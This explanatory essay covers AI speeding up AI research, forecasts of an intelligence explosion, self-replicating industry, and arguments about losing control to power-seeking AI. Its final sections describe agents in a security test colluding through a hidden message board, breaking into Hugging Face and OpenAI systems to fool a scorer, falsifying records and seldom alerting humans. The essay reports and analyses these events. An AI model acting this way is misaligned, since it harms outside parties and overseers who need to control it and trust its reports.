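The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

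The estimate relies on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

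*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

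The increase is smaller for measures closer to AI progress itself. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code, its researchers thought they produced four times as much, and its models improved twice as fast. These figures come from different months and different groups, so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit what one would expect if progress depended on other things besides code.

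Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be for overall progress to double. The calculation has three steps:

1. Better software and more training compute both make AI more capable. If they used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
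2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not become more plentiful, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which makes it four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises over time. After several months, it might be about ten times the old level.

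Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain, and notes that it roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain. A tenfold gain means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

This is evidence for Good's feedback, but we can't tell from it whether r is above 1. Anthropic is still handing over more of its research to AI and adding chips, and either could keep progress accelerating for a time. The value of r will matter most once AI does nearly all the work and those one-off gains have run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is important for the coming year but is weaker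 evidence about the ten doublings after that.

Measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete need similar caution. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In its three examples, each about a year apart, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks that take a person four minutes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks that take an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take twelve hours. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models cannot establish a trend, but these do not show acceleration. METR is also running out of hard enough tasks for its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

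### Famous proofs and ordinary mistakes

In 2026, OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that only three years earlier, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. He sees the progress in mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI research.

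Patel also discusses an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research may need them even less. A proof without new ideas may disappoint mathematicians, who want to understand their subject. An AI company mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model and does not need a theory of why it works. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, but Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. An AI that persistently combines existing ideas might find many such missed opportunities.

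The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because results in AI research are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation and near certainty, so a system can make a million attempts and keep the one that works. Testing a new way to train a model takes chips and time, the result may be ambiguous, and a method that succeeds on a small model may fail on a large one. AI research is therefore more like mathematics when small experiments give clear results, as in Anthropic's test of code speed, than when an idea must be tested on a full-sized model.

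The agents are also unreliable at ordinary work. OpenAI's system solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations, but in October the company's agents still failed at about one in five checks on training runs. An occasional brilliant result is valuable in mathematics even if a thousand attempts fail, but in a long chain of research steps, an unnoticed mistake can spoil everything that follows, much as a single failed stage stops a model from replicating.

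In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like the predicted change there. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. This is a good reason to doubt that they could soon take over most office jobs, but a weaker one in AI research, where goals are easier to measure and the companies can build their tools around the models' weaknesses.

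### Forecasts

By late 2026, well-informed people disagreed by more than a decade about when an intelligence explosion would happen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that a model would probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade, but he changed his position between the summer and November. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest forecasts (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Two other AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, compared their expectations in a conversation titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

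| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | A model fully trains its successor | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target date of March 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
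| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasts are for different events, some of which require much more progress than others. A model could train a successor that isn't much better, and AI could match the best AI researchers without being able to overthrow anyone. Clark and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the technology, though outsiders such as Christiano and Kokotajlo expect change at least as soon.

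Cotra points out that naively extrapolating METR's findings would put superintelligence less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability keeps speeding up the research that produces the next one. This requires that the remaining bottlenecks be overcome and that discoveries not get harder too quickly, and one year of faster progress cannot establish either. Erdil's median of 2040 allows much more time for such obstacles.

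Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either would justify urgent planning. Even by Erdil's estimate, there is a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion in little more than two years. Governments often need longer than that to pass a major law and put it into effect.

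## Automated industry that builds more of itself

An intelligence explosion would change the physical world only as fast as people or machines could build what the AI designed. Today people do that building, and their number grows by about 1% a year. Robots that could do the same work would remove that limit, because they could build the factories that make more robots. An industrial explosion is the ever faster growth of physical production once machines can build and run more machines.

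In automated industry, the replicator is a whole economy, so no single machine needs to copy itself. Building a second steelworks requires more output from mines, power stations and toolmakers. In von Neumann's terms, industry as a whole is the constructor, the design files are the description, and AI replaces people as the controller.

### Closure and the lunar factory

A system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory has to make all its components and all the tools for making them to reach 100% closure.

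An early detailed design for self-replicating industry was a factory on the Moon. It came from a team that NASA gathered at the University of Santa Clara in California in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated plant under remote control that could build copies of itself, which could do the same. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land on the Moon. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract useful materials, make parts and assemble them, all on solar power. The team aimed for one copy a year.

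Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put closure at 90–96%. The rest, light but intricate items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth. The NASA team thought fuller closure was plausible. To prove it, they would have had to list every screw, spring and washer in the factory and show that the factory could make each one.

The few per cent of its mass that a factory cannot make can limit how fast factories multiply. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on the Moon makes 96% of its own mass, copies itself in a year and needs 4 tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy. If rockets deliver 40 tonnes a year, the Moon can gain at most ten factories a year. This limit has no effect for the first four years, while one factory becomes 16. In the fifth year, another doubling would take 64 tonnes of imports, so from then on growth continues at only ten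 factories a year. After 20 years there are 176 factories instead of about a million. If each factory made 99% of its own mass, there would be 624. Doubling can continue indefinitely only if factories make all their own parts or imports double too.

The world economy already makes all its own machines, but it has no way to make workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this the critical brake on physical production. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

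### What still needs people

An economy devoted to building more of itself would need miners, electricians and machinists, but hardly any waiters or lawyers. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5* (2026), Binder breaks the work in such an economy into tasks. More than half become unnecessary or could be done remotely by a worker at a computer. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, 8% involve looking at things and measuring them, and the remaining 33% require movement and manual skill.

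| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Driverless trucks haul ore | Maintain and repair equipment |
| Power | Trenching machines dig routes for cables | Lay, join and connect the cables |
| Chips | Machines carry out most of the production process | Install and service those machines |
| Factories | Driverless excavators and pile-drivers prepare some sites | Join pipes, bolt steel frames and fit out the interior |
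| Robots | Robot arms weld, and other machines cut and crimp wires | Route the wires and handle soft parts |

Every step requires installation, maintenance and repair. This work makes up only about 6% of the labour, but mines, power stations and chip plants would all eventually stop without it. It is also hard to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and the faulty part is often somewhere cramped and dark.

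Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This argument assumes that former office workers would move to mines and building sites and learn to splice cable, perhaps with an AI instructing them through an earpiece.

### How fast could it grow?

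Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025):

1. AI directs human workers. People who lose office jobs move into physical work, and AI tells them what to do and organises production better. Output could rise tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
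3. Nanotechnology replaces the robots. Very small machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Davidson and MacAskill argue in their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is plausible, because a second robot factory can produce as much as the first even if nobody has a new idea, whereas improvements in software tend to get harder to find.

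The best support for the second stage comes from Binder's calculations, which use the US government's input-output tables. These record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. For example, a steelworks needs ore, electricity and furnaces, and a furnace needs steel. If the economy puts all its output back into production, the quantities in these tables determine the fastest rate at which all its industries can grow together.

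Binder's *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026) gives automated industry a doubling time of about 14 months if labour is free and plants run their current hours. Including the cost of robots and computing raises this to 15 months. Running plants as hard as in a national emergency cuts it to 11 months, but construction delays and costlier mining bring it back to 14. If people consume part of the output, as one standard model of saving suggests, the doubling time rises to 26 months.

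Robots make little difference to these figures because they would be cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. Most of the delay comes from producing everything else, such as buildings, machinery and power stations.

Today's economy could not start at that speed because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026), Binder models the transition and finds that energy output would take about four years to double, then about two more to double again.

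These are calculations of what is physically possible. The transition model assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry, which no real economy has. On the other hand, Binder assumes no improvement on 2017 production methods. A commenter who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was.

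The third stage has much weaker support. Davidson and Hadshar rely on comparisons with biology and on experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubles. If the first doubling of the number of robots ever made took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the doubling time would fall to a week after 18 doublings, or just under five years. Robot makers could get through the first doublings quickly because they have made so few robots. Steelmakers have already made tens of billions of tonnes of steel, and even if their output doubled every year, they would need more than four years to double that total once. Robots could not keep doubling every week unless the supply of their materials grew as fast.

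### Growth in real industries and in nature

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a sudden need made factories expand quickly. The table converts the growth rates in these cases into doubling times and adds AI chips, from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

| Annual production of | Doubling time |
|---|---|
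| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| AI chips, by computing power, since 2024 | 9 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months |
| Robot arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years |

A doubling time of a year is therefore not unusual for a single industry. But the wartime industries grew by taking workers, steel and whole car factories from the rest of the economy. In an industrial explosion everything has to double together, and no national economy has come close to doing that in a year. China's grew by about 10% a year for three decades, doubling about every seven years. The comparison with Binder's one-year figure is not quite fair, since China could not manufacture workers as an automated industry could.

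Some living things double much faster. Fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, and some bacteria need only 20 minutes. This shows that machinery made of ordinary atoms can copy itself quickly. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, and neither flies nor bacteria smelt metal or build power stations.

### More AI workers

Companies can add AI workers as fast as they can add chips to run them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that currently limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports their estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on the best models. Since agents don't sleep, they would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. Cheaper models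 could work as many hours as about eight billion full-time employees.

The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At those rates, the number of agents that can be run doubles every five and a half months, and computing power doubles about every nine.

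These figures measure hours worked rather than useful work done. An agent that fails at half its tasks still works a 168-hour week, and millions of agents may interfere with one another's work. The economist Phil Trammell argued in an Epoch AI report of July 2026 that progress might depend on how well people or machines can divide research among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results. The chips also need data centres and electricity, which could delay their use.

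If the number of AI agents keeps growing faster than the number of power stations, AI will be able to produce designs much faster than industry can build them. Industrial capacity would then limit the pace of change, at least until robots had expanded it.

### Materials, energy and construction time

Binder argues that minerals would not slow growth much, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is the closest to an exception. The ore that miners dug in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is about 0.5%. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Somewhere near 0.1%, the copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the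 same current, but it weighs half as much.

Oil would run short sooner, because building four times today's stock of factories and machines with current methods would use up most of what remains. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. One reader of *AI industrial takeoff part 1* pointed out that four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed.

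Waste heat sets a later limit, as it does for nanomachines. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. In Freitas's model, a planet 4°C warmer radiates 10^16 watts more, which is 500 times what people use now. If energy use rose in step with output and came from nuclear power, industry would cause that much warming after nine doublings. Greater efficiency would postpone it, and so would solar power, because sunlight warms the Earth anyway.

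Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. If the economy doubles every ten months, a two-year project ties up money for more than two doublings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and robots working around the clock might manage three to six months. Another reader thought chip plants would be the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not at the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so it could start building more plants early, though Binder had not studied the question in detail. The lunar factory is a reason to take this worry seriously, since a part can be a tiny share of the total and still delay everything else.

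### Who would want it, and who could stop it?

A third reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Ordinary demand could support a few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that, growth would need owners who wanted something without an obvious limit, such as military power. A few such owners might be enough, because those who reinvest more would outgrow the rest. If two countries start with equal production and the same potential growth rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's production after two years.

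Binder uses the same reasoning against the idea that regulation would stop an industrial explosion. If one country bans the robots, another can allow them and become vastly richer, so "someone would say yes". This is a good argument against relying on national bans, but Binder overlooks closure. A small permissive country would still have to import most of its machines. For example, only ASML, a Dutch company, sells some of the equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. Others could limit the whole process by withholding such a scarce input, or chokepoint, until the country could make it or do without it.

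Automated factories would also be far easier to find and stop than mirror bacteria, because they are large, stay in one place and need power lines that people can cut. While people still control the police and the army, they could stop an industrial explosion, though they might not. That could change if the factories made weapons. If production doubled every year, a country or an AI with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

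### Robots in 2026

Robots that move goods and people are already common. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots, and Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities. Humanoid robots are much less advanced. Manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière note that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. In one demonstration, 1X's NEO robot loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry, but a person wearing a headset was controlling it remotely.

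The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity because it depends on a rich sense of touch, which current methods do not try to reproduce. The skin of each human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Binder answers that most work doesn't need human dexterity. People who use a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers worked by a cable, can farm and weld. Software has also been improving quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manual tasks he judged beyond existing robots, and within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. By mid-2026 no robot had completed Holson's harder second set.

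Hooks and grippers weaken Brooks's objection for new factories, where engineers can design the work to suit the machines. The objection remains strong for repairs in old buildings, where a worker may have to find a connector by touch. Binder guesses that a few per cent of tasks would defeat today's robots even if an AGI were controlling them.

Making enough robots would also take time. Most of their components are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world now makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière thought that if demand soared at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories, production could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

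If each robot did the work of four people by running day and night, factories making 10 million robots a year would take 90 years to match today's world workforce of about 3.6 billion. If the robots helped build more factories and production doubled every year, it would take less than seven years.

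## Loss of control to AI that outplans its overseers

People can find a robot factory and cut its power lines. That would be much harder if an AI system ran the factory, expected the attempt and had prepared for it. The argument that AI could take control from people in this way has four premises:

1. An AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend.
2. Resources help with most aims, and so does staying switched on, so the system seeks power and resists shutdown.
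3. The system can foresee attempts to correct it and can defeat them.
4. No rival, human or machine, can hold the system in check.

All four conditions must hold for the same system, or for systems working together. A chatbot with odd aims is only a nuisance if people can retrain it, and a system that plans brilliantly is useful if its aims match those of its makers.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided a similar argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. He gave two of the premises only a 40% probability. One was that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look worth using. The other was that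 some of this power-seeking will go as far as disempowering nearly everyone.

### Aims that nobody intended

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so in training they reward something they can measure. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a sensible reward can teach the wrong aim if two aims produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials.

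Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses these examples and accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong aims. But a system that cares a little too much about green tea threatens nobody. The argument depends on a system being willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve some other goal, and Thorstad finds no evidence that training errors are that severe. Many of the examples involve very simple programs, whereas language models understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with Russell's task. It refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

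This answer shows that the model could identify what people want. It is weaker evidence of what a model will do days into a task it cannot complete by permitted means.

### Power as a means to other ends

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that has to book a train ticket must stay switched on until it has done so, and money and access to the railway's website make the job easier. Instrumental convergence is the main support for the second premise.

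Thorstad separates three claims that often appear as one:

- Power would help most agents achieve their goals.
- Most agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but only the third leads to catastrophe. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with several aims might hold back for similar reasons. Some researchers have tried to get from the first claim to the third with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a certain kind of model, the best strategy under most possible reward functions is to keep options open. Thorstad argues that these theorems do not establish the third claim. Another philosopher,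 Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some things are useful for nearly any goal but doubts that power is one of them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney proves that power is, in a precise sense, useful to an agent that has randomly chosen final goals and plans several choices ahead. However, it is often impossible to tell which choice brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, it is at least as good for any goal. But running a bank and running a newspaper open up different possibilities, so the better choice depends on the goal. Near-absolute power is a special case, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have nearly everything that other positions offer.

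The second premise therefore predicts little about an agent's behavior unless the agent has a real chance of taking over. This limits what developers can learn from tests, because a system that does not seek power when it has no chance of keeping it might behave differently once it could keep it.

### Faults and planners

An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, and could change its approach after each countermeasure. Most machine failures, by contrast, are passive. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to avoid the clean-up.

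Engineers often protect dangerous equipment with several imperfect barriers, because an accident has to get past all of them at once. A planner that can work out why an attempt failed, and keep its progress, can deal with the barriers one at a time. This can take far fewer attempts. For example, someone opening a lock with three ten-digit dials may need 1,000 tries if they can only test whole combinations, but at most 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

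A planning AI can also attack the countermeasures. In the earlier clean-up example, crews could remove a fixed number of copies a day, and the replicators did nothing to stop them. An AI could mislead the crews, or behave well until they left. It might then pass the point of no return while it still looked small and obedient.

These advantages depend on the system surviving its failures. If people shut it down after its first failed attempt, it gets one try, not 30. People also decide much of how they build AI and what it can access, whereas chimpanzees, in Carlsmith's comparison, did nothing to steer human evolution. A better planner can still lose from a bad enough position, as a chess master would if they started without most of their pieces. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the third premise more directly, because they doubt that anyone can build machines capable enough to disempower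 humanity.

### One dominant system or many copies

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority is enough depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Such an advantage may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant system would have to be safe from retaliation and from later rivals.

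The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that much of what stops people from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an AI. For example, an AI might be willing to bet everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, which people are reluctant to do.

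A single system could pull that far ahead only if progress were very fast. Suppose two companies are six months apart. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible during an intelligence explosion.

In Carlsmith's version, many systems could each gain some power until together they left people with none, even if no single system dominated. Drexler argued in 2019 that people could prevent this by using several advanced systems to check one another, provided the systems differed and could not easily collude.

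Copies of one model might be poor at checking one another. If 700 people joined a conspiracy and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in 1,000. But copies of a model have the same training and tend to respond to an argument in the same way, so if one finds a reason to keep quiet, the others probably will too.

### The Hugging Face incident

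In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to plan an attack on another company, and none is known to have alerted a human. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did and wrote. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's invitation.

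OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In each of 898 tasks, an agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain hidden data, called the flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible.

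Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one found that it could leave messages in a service all the agents shared, and it asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and one agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also made rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

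On 11 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board soon joined in, and about 700 took part in total. They gained deep access to the company's systems and obtained some private data.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes the test, and they believed that the scorer would check their records and fail them for using the wrong method. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer. The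 attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags on the first day.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few declined to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and no email went out. Agents considered alerting humans in only three to six of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

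### How it ended, and what remains unknown

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI had still not noticed, and over the next six days agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the tests, and by the next day it had linked its agents to the attack.

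The investigators had six days at OpenAI to answer seven questions they had agreed with the company, which also set the dates they could examine. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they point out. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

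The most awkward limitation is that people did not have time to read all the transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and often accepting an agent's own view of events. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

### A warning or a misnomer?

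Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last that people would get. Six months earlier, most known cheating had involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. Compared with that cheating, Cotra wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Cotra thought agents could probably maintain a hidden operation there within another six months. They could then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company and later governments gave AI more and more work.

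"Halfway" is just an impression. The incident resembles only the beginning of the path Cotra describes, and the later steps depend on people continuing to hand over work without noticing anything wrong.

Others object to calling the agents "rogue". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, replies in the same article that "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. The later reports support Hobbhahn's view. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

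A stronger objection concerns responsibility. In the Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio lists three human decisions: turning off safeguards, setting impossible tasks and leaving a connection to the outside world. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid blame for neglecting basic engineering. OpenAI's own follow-up tests partly support these critics. The tests showed that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT.

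Khlaaf can be right about who was to blame while Cotra is right about what AI agents can now do, and people need to know what the agents can do whoever was at fault. The disagreement that matters for the future is whether better security would be enough. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that it would not prevent similar incidents on its own as agents become more capable. The agents' use of previously unknown security flaws supports this view, since engineers cannot fix flaws they do not know about.

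Salvaggio also points out that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model running 1,200 times. The number exaggerates how many separate decisions the agents made, but this does little to ease the fear that copies will all make the same bad decision. The agents also did not act as a single mind, since they interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol agents cooperated with the research model's copies, so using two different models did not provide the kind of check Drexler had in mind.

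### Which premises the incident supports

The first premise gets the most support. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass the test, but they pursued that aim by means OpenAI had ruled out. Some also took on new aims from the group and worked on projects that could not help with their own tasks.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, which are useful for many purposes. But several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, to give the others information about the scorer. Many of these volunteers thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. This behavior is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts self-preservation only if it serves an aim, but it shows that developers cannot assume every agent will resist shutdown.

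Support for the third premise is weaker. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the shared service in early July after heavy use by agents caused an outage. The rebuild wiped an earlier message board, but new agents found another way to communicate within a day of starting. These agents got past obstacles, but they did not outplan overseers who were trying to stop them. When the coordinators suddenly stopped, the group could not respond effectively. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but these were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people.

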